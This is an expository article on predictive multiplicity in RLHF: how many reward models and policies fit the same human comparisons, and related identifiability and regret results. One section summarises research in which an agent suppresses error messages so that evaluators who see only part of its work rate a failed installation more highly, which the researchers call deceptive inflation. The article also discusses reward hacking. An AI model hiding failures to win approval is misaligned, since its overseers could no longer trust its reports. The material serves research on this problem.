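# Predictive multiplicity among policies that fit the same human feedback equally well

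## How models are trained on human feedback, and why several can fit it equally well

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models fit the same data about equally well but give conflicting outputs on the same input. Statisticians first encountered it in models that make one prediction about one case, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. It also arises in the language models behind chat assistants. Developers train these partly on human judgements of the form "answer A is better than answer B", but people can judge only a tiny share of the answers a model might give. Many models can therefore match those judgements equally well and still behave differently everywhere else, and the developer releases one of them.

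### From comparisons to a policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text and does little else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large base model is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the name and then continues with unrelated fragments of web text. A model that has had further training answers in two sentences and stops.

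Developers first fine-tune the base model on written examples of good answers. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy. A policy is a model that acts or answers, described by the probability π(y|x) that it gives output y for prompt x.

The reference policy then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone have no single correct example to imitate. The comparisons for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed, covered about 33,000 prompts.

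A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Fitting it requires some assumption that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

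The logistic function σ turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 3 into 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). An answer that nobody compared has no term in that average. The network still scores it, because the same weights produce all the scores, but that score isn't based on any human judgement of that answer.

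Next comes the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards the high scorers. Reward alone makes a poor target. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those people compared, and a policy that moves away from them can collect reward for the model's mistakes, so that the score rises while true quality falls (overoptimization, or reward hacking). Developers therefore charge the policy for leaving the reference policy, and maximise

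average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts weight on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the price.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π_r. The optimal policy therefore scales each answer's reference probability up or down according to its reward, more strongly when β is small. Real training only approximates this optimum.

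*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the formula for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. This leaves the policy as the only unknown in the Bradley–Terry probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, though it has flaws of its own.

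Leading developers now combine RLHF with other methods. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one part of a longer "post-training" process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and recipes that train several specialist models and distil them into one. Developers still use comparisons where answers can't be checked automatically, especially for style and for preferences that are hard to measure.

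### Three answers and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. People compare A with B, and 73% choose A. Nobody compares C with anything. Two reward models fit these judgements. The table shows the policy each one yields when β = 1 and the reference policy gives all three answers the same probability.

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Policy 1 | Reward model 2 | Policy 2 |
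|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 66.5% | 1 | 11.4% |
| B | 0 | 24.5% | 0 | 4.2% |
| C | −1 | 9.0% | 3 | 84.4% |

Both reward models put A one unit above B, so both assign the observed choice a probability of 0.73. Their likelihoods are therefore equal, and no number of further comparisons between A and B would change that. The resulting policies differ in how often they produce C. Under reward model 1, A, B and C have weights e¹, e⁰ and e⁻¹, or about 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so policy 1 produces C about 9% of the time (0.37 out of 4.09). Under reward model 2, the weight of C is e³, or about 20.1, so policy 2 produces C about 84% of the time (20.1 out of 23.8).

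If A and B keep rewards of 1 and 0, the fit stays perfect for any reward c given to C, not just −1 or 3. The probability of C is e^c / (e + 1 + e^c), which can take any value between 0 and 1. DPO has the same problem, because its loss on these comparisons depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is 2.72 in both policies.

The judgements don't determine how likely C is, so that has to depend on other things, including β and the reference policy. At β = 0.5 the two policies give C just under 2% and 98%, and at β = 10 they give it 30% and 39%. If the reference policy gives C only 1% and splits the rest evenly between A and B, then at β = 1 the two trained policies give C 0.2% and 10%. A heavy penalty can hide most of the conflict between the reward models, but it also removes most of the preference people did express, leaving A only 1.1 times as likely as B at β = 10.

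Real reward models have more structure than a separate free number for each answer, which somewhat limits the rewards that can fit the data. Liu and colleagues analyze the linear case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the prompt and answer (4,096 features in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 12,288 in GPT-3). The comparisons constrain the weights only through the differences between the features of winners and losers. If C shares features with A, a comparison of A with B also gives some information about C. But any change to the weights that is at right angles to every difference in the data leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, and it may greatly change the reward of an unjudged answer.

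### The candidate set

The candidate set contains every model whose fit to the feedback is within a stated margin of the best. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people give very different accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) brought the name into statistics. One of his examples was choosing the best five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest but differ in which variables appear important. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

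Breiman was concerned with explanation, since nobody can infer the causes from one equation if several fit. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) focused on the people affected by predictions, and they named predictive multiplicity and defined its standard measures. They take the classifier h₀ with the lowest error on the training data, collect every classifier whose error is at most ε higher, and count the cases on which these disagree with h₀. Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one of these classifiers decides differently from h₀. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer replaced h₀ with one of them.

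The smallest example from Marx and colleagues has 100 cases in four groups of 25, one at each corner of a square, with the positive cases on one diagonal and the negative cases on the other. A straight line can classify at most three corners correctly, and there are four ways to do that, each with a different corner wrong. Any two of these four classifiers disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%, and no case gets the same prediction from all four, so ambiguity is 100%. Marx and colleagues found similar disagreement in ProPublica's records for COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best but contradicted it on over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

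They also prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the error of the best model plus ε, because whenever two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong. Discrepancy in the square example equals this limit. The limit is high for human feedback because even a perfect reward model mispredicts many individual choices (27% of them when people split 73 to 27), so it allows models that fit the feedback well to disagree often.

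Policies output probabilities, so a count of contradictions is a crude measure of how they differ. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) uses the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the candidates give to one case. For answer C, the two policies in the table already give a range of 9% to 84%. The same study found that the severity of multiplicity varied considerably with the performance metric used to define the candidates, and that the dataset with the worst discrepancy did not have the worst ambiguity.

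A claim that many models fit equally well means little until someone specifies which models belong in the set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and object that most definitions hold the data and the type of model fixed and consider only a single loss. Their definition lets any of the developer's choices vary, from data cleaning to the evaluation criteria, and puts two models in the same set when they differ by no more than a stated threshold on every chosen metric.

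No one can list the whole set of equally good models for a large neural network. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that full lists exist for some simple models, such as small decision trees, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls the task generally intractable. The usual substitute, described in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026), is to retrain from different random starting weights, discard the models that miss the margin, and repeat until enough remain. This finds only models that the training procedure tends to reach, so it probably understates how many exist. The undercount matters less for the question of which model gets released, because a developer cannot release a model that training never produces.

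*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) applies the term "Rashomon effect" to policies that take the same action in every state they visit but differ internally, such as in which input features they rely on. This usage can mislead, because the outputs of such policies never conflict and so show no predictive multiplicity.

### Four situations that look alike

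Adding 5 to every score of reward model 1 changes (1, 0, −1) to (6, 5, 4), but the differences between scores stay the same, and so does the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Comparing raw scores would wrongly count such rewards as distinct, which is a good reason to measure multiplicity on the policies' outputs. Reward models 1 and 2 do imply different preferences, because they agree on A and B but differ by 4 units on C.

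Scarce data leave a different kind of uncertainty, which more comparisons can reduce. If only 100 people compared A with B and 73 chose A, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%, which puts the reward difference between about 0.6 and 1.5. C may also be missing because the sample is small. If the reference policy occasionally produces C, a larger sample will eventually include comparisons between C and A. Reward model 1 predicts that 88% of people will choose A in those comparisons and reward model 2 predicts 12%, so a few dozen answers would be enough to tell which prediction is closer.

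That remedy fails if the method of collecting comparisons never produces C. A held-out test set collected the same way will not contain C either, so the two reward models will score alike on it however large it is. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this condition its current name. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score alike on held-out data, which becomes a problem when those models behave differently under new conditions. Their simplest case is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the illness's length, so a fast-spreading short illness and a slower, longer one can produce the same early curve. In their simulation, two such pairs of values fitted the early data identically but predicted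 peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the arbitrary value at which the fitting began.

The same group trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On the standard test, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average reflects the familiar problem of hard new inputs, but D'Amour and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign of underspecification. They contrast this with cases in which the training data themselves favour a bad shortcut, such as relying on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. In those cases, one would expect every retrained model to show the same defect. When a procedure is underspecified, some models may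 handle the new conditions well, but the standard test can't be used to identify them. RLHF is exposed to this problem by design, because people judge answers from the reference policy, while the reward model must then score answers from a policy that is moving away from it.

Disagreement among the people who gave the feedback is separate from disagreement among the models that fit it equally well. The 73% figure could mean that each person picks A about three times in four, or that 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward difference in either case. More feedback of the right kind could reveal such a split but would not remove it, and the split would remain even if the candidate set shrank to a single model.

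## Proofs about what unlimited feedback leaves undecided

In the example of answers A, B and C, the reward of C was undetermined because nobody compared C with anything. A theorist can remove this gap by assuming that people compare every possible pair of outcomes an unlimited number of times. Any ambiguity that remains comes from the kind of feedback, and more of the same feedback won't reduce it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of feedback, including the comparisons behind RLHF. For comparisons, less remains than the example suggests, but only under strong assumptions about what people see and how they judge.

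### Groups of rewards that fit equally well

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function R into data f(R). For comparisons, f(R) lists the probability that people choose one outcome over another, for every pair of outcomes. Reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data, a sound learning method finds the group that contains the true reward, but the data don't determine which member of the group it is.

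Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the developer does with the reward. Let g(R) be the intended result, such as the policy that earns the most reward. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in a group leads to the same result, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Adding 5 to every score is harmless. Doubling every score is also harmless if the developer wants the policy with the highest reward, because doubling keeps all policies in the same order. Under the penalised objective of RLHF, however, doubling has the same effect as halving the penalty β, so it changes how often the policy gives each answer.

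The test only classifies the ambiguity as harmless or not. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how much performance a given use can lose because of the ambiguity, and propose making choices that account for the worst reward in the group.

The theorems concern agents that act over many steps. A chat answer is the special case with one step. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. Together these make up a transition, and the reward function gives every transition a number. A trajectory is the whole record of states and actions from the start onwards, which the theorems allow to run forever, and a fragment is a finite stretch of one. The return G adds up the rewards along the way and counts later ones for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

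G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing which policy is best. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The first step then adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do all later pairs, so the return of an infinite trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every infinite trajectory that starts in s₀.

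### What comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick the first of two trajectories with probability σ(λ(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the trajectories' returns. This is the Bradley–Terry model with returns in place of rewards and an extra parameter λ. Mistakes become rarer as λ grows. The table lists what five kinds of feedback leave undecided, even in unlimited amounts.

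| Feedback | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Does it fix the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (Theorem 3.8) | Any change to impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories (3.9) | Shaping with equal credit at all starting states; any change to unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments (3.10) | At least a change of scale and any change to impossible transitions; more in some environments | Not always |
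| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories (3.11) | At least equal-credit shaping, a change of scale and any change to unreachable transitions | Not always |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over trajectories (3.12) | Equal-credit shaping, a change of scale and any change to unreachable transitions | Yes |

The proof for noisy fragments takes one line of algebra. An empty fragment, in which nothing happens, has a return of 0. People prefer a single step with reward R to the empty fragment with probability p = σ(λR), and solving for R gives

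R = (1/λ) · log(p / (1 − p))

If λ is 1 and people prefer the step to nothing 73% of the time, the step's reward is 1. Repeating this for every possible transition recovers the entire reward function. This method requires knowing λ, because the choices alone determine only the product λR. It also requires people to compare single steps with doing nothing, which is rarely a natural comparison.

Comparing every whole trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory determines all the returns up to one shared constant, because the reference's own return remains unknown. The rewards that produce those returns differ only by potential shaping with the same credit at every starting state, and by arbitrary changes to transitions that the agent can never reach. Comparing fragments gives more information about the reward because fragments stop partway. After n steps, a credit of γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the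 return, so shaping changes people's choices.

In both cases, the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best. So comparisons are enough to settle the choice of policy if people compare everything, make errors of the assumed kind, and use the policy in the environment they judged. In the example with answer C, only the first condition failed.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that, for tasks that can end at different times, the result can fail if people compare only fragments of equal length. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so that the best policy heads straight there. If 2 is added to the reward of every step, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, and the best policy avoids the goal forever. Yet the totals of two fragments of equal length rise by the same amount,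 so no preference between them changes. Theorem 3.8 avoids this problem because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including the empty one. Knox and colleagues also found that this ambiguity made the standard method do extremely badly in simple grid worlds where reaching a goal ended the task, until they added a correction.

### Why mistakes reveal more than a perfect ranking

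Suppose three outcomes have values of 0, 1 and 10. An agent can have the middle outcome for certain or take an even gamble between the worst and the best. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the values are 0, 9 and 10, the gamble is still worth 5, but the agent should refuse it and take the certain 9. A person who never errs ranks the outcomes in the same order in both cases. Even unlimited error-free comparisons of the outcomes therefore can't determine whether the agent should gamble.

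Mistakes of the assumed kind do reveal which set of values people hold. If λ is 1, people choose the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time under the first set and 99.99% of the time under the second. The rate of mistakes therefore shows how far apart two outcomes are in value, but it measures large gaps poorly. People choose the worse outcome about once in 8,100 comparisons when the gap is 9 and once in 1,100 when it is 7, so telling these gaps apart takes thousands of comparisons of the same pair.

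All of this depends on the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If people chose the worse option in 10% of comparisons no matter how large the gap between the two, the error rate would carry no information about the size of the gap, and the feedback would reveal only the order of the options.

Knox and colleagues use the same idea to prove that error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best policy. In their decision problem, a safe action yields 0 and a risky one yields either 11 or −10, with equal chances. Lowering the 11 to 9 leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, but it makes the safe action the better choice instead of the risky one.

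People who make no mistakes can also reveal magnitudes if they choose between gambles (lotteries). Someone who values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 10 is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best outcome and a 90% chance of the worst. If the values are 0, 9 and 10, the chance of the best outcome has to be 90% for the person to be indifferent. Theorem 3.12 extends this classic argument, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, to trajectories. The choices determine the returns up to an added constant and a change of scale, so they determine the ranking of all policies.

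A preference order alone can still determine the relative sizes of rewards when different trajectories reuse the same steps. In one environment from Skalse and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, and a person's indifference between the two fixes the ratio of the rewards. But in another, one rewarding step leads to a state where nothing more happens, and any positive reward for that step gives the same order.

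Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, showed that a ranking alone determines all returns, up to a constant and a change of scale, if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and people rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the environment makes impossible. If people rank only the possible sequences, the result can fail. For example, in an environment shaped like a tree, whose branches never rejoin, one can stretch the returns in any way that preserves their order.

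Text generation has this tree shape, because each sequence of words has only one history. Perfect rankings of answers would therefore not determine the differences between their rewards, and RLHF depends on those differences even when no outside gamble is involved. If the reference policy gives three answers equal probability and the penalty is β = 5, rewards of 0, 1 and 10 produce a policy that gives the middle answer 13% of the time. Rewards of 0, 9 and 10 rank the answers the same way but raise that to 42%.

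### Rewards that fail in a new environment

Skalse and colleagues also ask what happens when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y, each half the time, and both are truly worth 1. A learner that observes only the action's average reward could assign 501 to X and −499 to Y, since these also average 1. In a new environment where X occurs 60% of the time, the action's true average reward is still 1, but the learned values give 101, or −99 if the learner had swapped the two numbers.

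Theorem 4.2 generalises the example to any state and action whose possible results have different probabilities in the two environments. For any target number, some reward function has the correct average in the first environment and the target as its average in the second. The proof solves two linear equations, one for each environment, which always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

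The theorem applies only when rewards can depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, each action in a given state has a single reward, so no reward can be shifted between X and Y. That restriction is common, but it is justified only when people don't care which result occurs.

The theorem covers feedback that depends only on the average value of actions. The main example is demonstrations, from which inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals behind observed behaviour. The theorem does not cover noisy comparisons of trajectories, because people see whether X or Y occurred and would almost always choose X if it were really worth 1,000 more. Comparisons still don't determine the reward of transitions that are unreachable during training. For example, if people judge an agent only in a sandbox without internet access, their comparisons don't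 determine the reward of anything it might do online.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if a new environment differs in even one state from the one where the demonstrations were given, some rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well rank all policies in opposite orders in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in nearly all environments, because reward terms that cancel exactly under one discount factor don't cancel under another.

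One remedy is to combine sources of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. However, most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and the researchers expect feedback from several environments to reduce ambiguity more.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

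The theorems on comparisons assume that people see the whole trajectory. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that users give ChatGPT a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages it read. In their model, the evaluator sees a sequence of observations o and forms a belief B(s|o), the probability of each full trajectory s given o. The evaluator estimates the return as the average of G(s) under that belief, written (B·G)(o). Choices follow the usual formula, with these estimates in place of the true returns.

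Suppose that the learner knows the evaluator's belief exactly and has unlimited comparisons. By Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues, a return function G̃ fits the feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here G is the true return function and c is a constant. The kernel ker B contains every function of trajectories that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation sequence. Γ adds up state rewards into returns, and its image im Γ contains every function of trajectories that is the return function of some reward function. G′ must be in both sets, so it is a possible return function that the evaluator cannot detect. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of these sets the ambiguity. A change within the ambiguity can alter which policy is best, unlike potential shaping, which usually changes returns only by a constant.

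Their main example is an agent that installs Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 if the error message appears in the log. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages, and a hidden failure costs 6. (The extra cost is adjustable in the original example, and 1 is the value from the experiments.)

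The first case is an ordinary RLHF system, which assumes that evaluators see everything. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. An evaluator who thinks these two explanations equally likely estimates a return of −2, the average of 1 and −5. A visible failure gets −4. Hiding the error therefore looks better than showing it, even though its actual return is −5, unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation and show that DPO has the same problem. It does not involve multiplicity, because the feedback favors a single, wrong policy.

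Multiplicity appears once the learner corrects for what the evaluator can't see. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average reward of these two kinds of success. Suppose installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees a success thinks there is a 20% chance the agent was suppressing errors. The table compares the true reward with another that fits the feedback equally well.

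| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success with errors shown | 10 | 0 |
| Success with errors suppressed | 10 | 50 |
| Average under the evaluator's belief | 10 | 10 |
| Expected return of a policy that shows errors | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Expected return of a policy that suppresses errors | 3 | 23 |

The evaluator would make the same choices under both rewards. A policy trained on the alternative suppresses errors and loses 0.5 of true return, and the loss grows with the severity of a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues conclude that, in general, the ambiguity can be large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret. Some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

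Feedback can sometimes resolve the ambiguity even when the evaluator sees only part of what the agent does. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy. A successful NumPy installation produces no message unless the agent requests a detailed log, so the evaluator can't distinguish a silent success from an agent that stopped after Python. The rewards that make up the return for stopping also occur in trajectories that the evaluator can recognise, so those trajectories determine that return. The return of a silent success can then be calculated from the average of the two returns.

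Lang and colleagues tested both examples in four settings with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never learned the best policy. The corrected method learned it in three settings and failed in one, a version of the CUDA example where ambiguity remained. The choice was also ambiguous in theory in another version, but the method found the best policy there, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They ran each setting ten times, and all ten runs produced the same policy. In the two ambiguous settings, the fitting procedure determined which policy was learned, since the feedback left that open. Rewards can therefore be mathematically ambiguous even when retrained models agree.

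The correction requires a belief that nobody can specify exactly. Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that if the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers a related case, in which the learner's own beliefs come from an inaccurate model of the environment. The error in those beliefs adds a term to the reward error that is separate from the usual finite-sample error, so extra comparisons alone do not remove it.

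### Finite data and wrong models of people

The negative results carry over to real training. If unlimited feedback can't distinguish two rewards, a finite amount can't either. The positive results may not carry over, because they need exact choice probabilities for every possible pair. They also describe the policy that maximises the reward, which real training may not find. Skalse and colleagues note that a developer who ends up with a suboptimal policy needs the reward to rank all policies correctly, and feedback that identifies the best policy may not be enough for that. The theorems also don't predict which member of a group a learning algorithm will produce, because that depends on the algorithm's biases, which the proofs leave out.

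They also assume that the learner has the right model of how people judge. If that model is wrong, the data may single out a reward that isn't the true one. For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate derive exactly which errors are tolerable. Suppose the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. If the developer needs only the best policy, it is enough that the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the developer needs the correct ranking of all policies, the learner can be wrong only about how consistently the demonstrator favors better actions. If the learner instead assumes a perfect demonstrator, no error is tolerable.

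Knox and colleagues argue that the standard model is wrong to assume people judge clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each one. In one illustration, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The standard model favours the first car, because only the second has lost any points so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much value its actions lose compared with the best possible ones. In a delivery game, this model predicted human participants' choices better and led to better policies. It also reduces the ambiguity, since unlimited judgements of this kind identify the best policies even if people never err. However, it adds the assumption that people can recognise the best action when they see it. The two models coincide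 when people compare two complete answers to one prompt, so the choice between them matters more when people judge parts of an agent's work.

Preferences are also hard to infer from people who are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer if they know only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. This assumption is weaker than Boltzmann rationality, and in general it isn't enough to recover the learner's full preferences, because a person can get better at choosing the best action without showing how the inferior ones compare.

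Comparisons also hide differences between people, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains in a review of the Bradley–Terry model's limits. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. The splits are the same in a second population where half rank the answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second. A developer looking for an acceptable compromise would want to know this second choice, but no number of pairwise comparisons pooled across people can reveal it, while rankings of three answers at a time would.

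Group preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of rewards reproduces such a pattern, so the Bradley–Terry model can only approximate it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates how departures from the model affect the number of comparisons needed to learn preferences over n outputs when developers choose pairs at random. The number grows like n log n if the model holds exactly, but like n² if it fails even slightly. For 500 outputs, ignoring constants and accuracy terms, that means about 250,000 comparisons instead of 3,100. The faster growth begins once the true choice probabilities depart from the model by about 0.000016. The departure in the paper's example, based on a typical level of agreement between annotators, is 0.08.

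## Proofs about limited feedback and about policies trained directly on it

Real datasets leave out most of the answers a model could give. Several proofs show that a close fit to such data does not rule out a very bad policy, whether the developer trains a reward model first or uses DPO. Most prove only that such a policy exists, not that training would produce it.

### Low error and high regret

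Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, compare the error of a learned reward r̂ with the regret of the policy that maximises it:

error = average of |r̂ − r| over the training distribution D, divided by the range of the true reward r

regret = (J_best − J(π)) / (J_best − J_worst)

J(π) is the average true reward of policy π, and regret is scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given error ε and regret L, the distribution D is safe if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. Safety therefore depends on the worst case among all reward models that are close to the truth on the training data.

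If D gives every answer some probability, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. For a single prompt, a mistake about an answer counts towards the average error in proportion to that answer's probability, so the mistake can be large only if the answer is rare. Regret is therefore at most ε divided by the probability of the rarest answer. With 1,000 equally common answers, guaranteeing regret below 10% requires an error below 0.01%. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of length 100, so the guarantee has no practical value for language models.

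Suppose the allowed error is fixed at ε and some bad policy gives only answers that together make up less than ε of the training distribution. A reward model can give these answers the highest score and be correct everywhere else, so its error stays below ε even though the bad policy maximises its score. If ε is 1% and a prompt has more than 100 bad answers, at least one of them must have a probability below 1% under any training distribution, so no training distribution rules out this failure.

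Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist when the developer penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Under the KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so even a very rare answer needs only a moderately high reward to dominate. Suppose one bad answer has a true reward of 0 and all others have a true reward of 1. The table shows the false reward that would make the trained policy give the bad answer 90% of the time, and the resulting error if the training data come from the reference policy.

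| Reference probability of the bad answer | False reward at β = 1 | Error | False reward at β = 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.4 | 0.12% | 115 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.0 | 0.0017% | 161 | 0.016% |

A heavier penalty raises the error, but a rarer answer lowers it again. These false rewards lie far outside the true range, but developers often clip or normalise rewards during training. If they clipped these rewards to between 0 and 1, the bad answer could at best tie with the others and would stay as rare as before.

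The argument so far concerns the worst reward model within the margin, but training might return a better one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) instead studies the reward model with the highest likelihood, which standard training aims to find. When the true reward is linear in known features, this estimate converges to the truth in the directions the comparisons cover. Even so, the paper constructs a problem with four answers in which always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 (in units of reward) for every sample size above one.

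In a simpler case, people compare A with B thousands of times but C with A only once. A is the best answer, and C is truly worth one unit less. C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting model gives C the highest reward allowed, and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer will pick C and lose one unit. The expected loss is therefore 0.27, and more comparisons between A and B don't reduce it. Zhu and colleagues prove that a rule that discounts rarely compared answers avoids the failure in their own example.

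### How well the data cover a policy

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measure coverage by the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. The average is about 2 for a policy that gives A 99% and C 1%. It rises to about 98 if the policy gives C 99% and A 1%, because the data contain little information about C.

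For a guarantee, DPO needs a number of comparisons that grows with the largest coefficient of any policy it might return, which is 100 in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that a more conservative method needs a number that grows only with the coefficient of the policy it is meant to match, which is about 2 here for the policy that mostly answers A. They conclude that overoptimization is partly due to DPO itself, since the same data can support a better guarantee.

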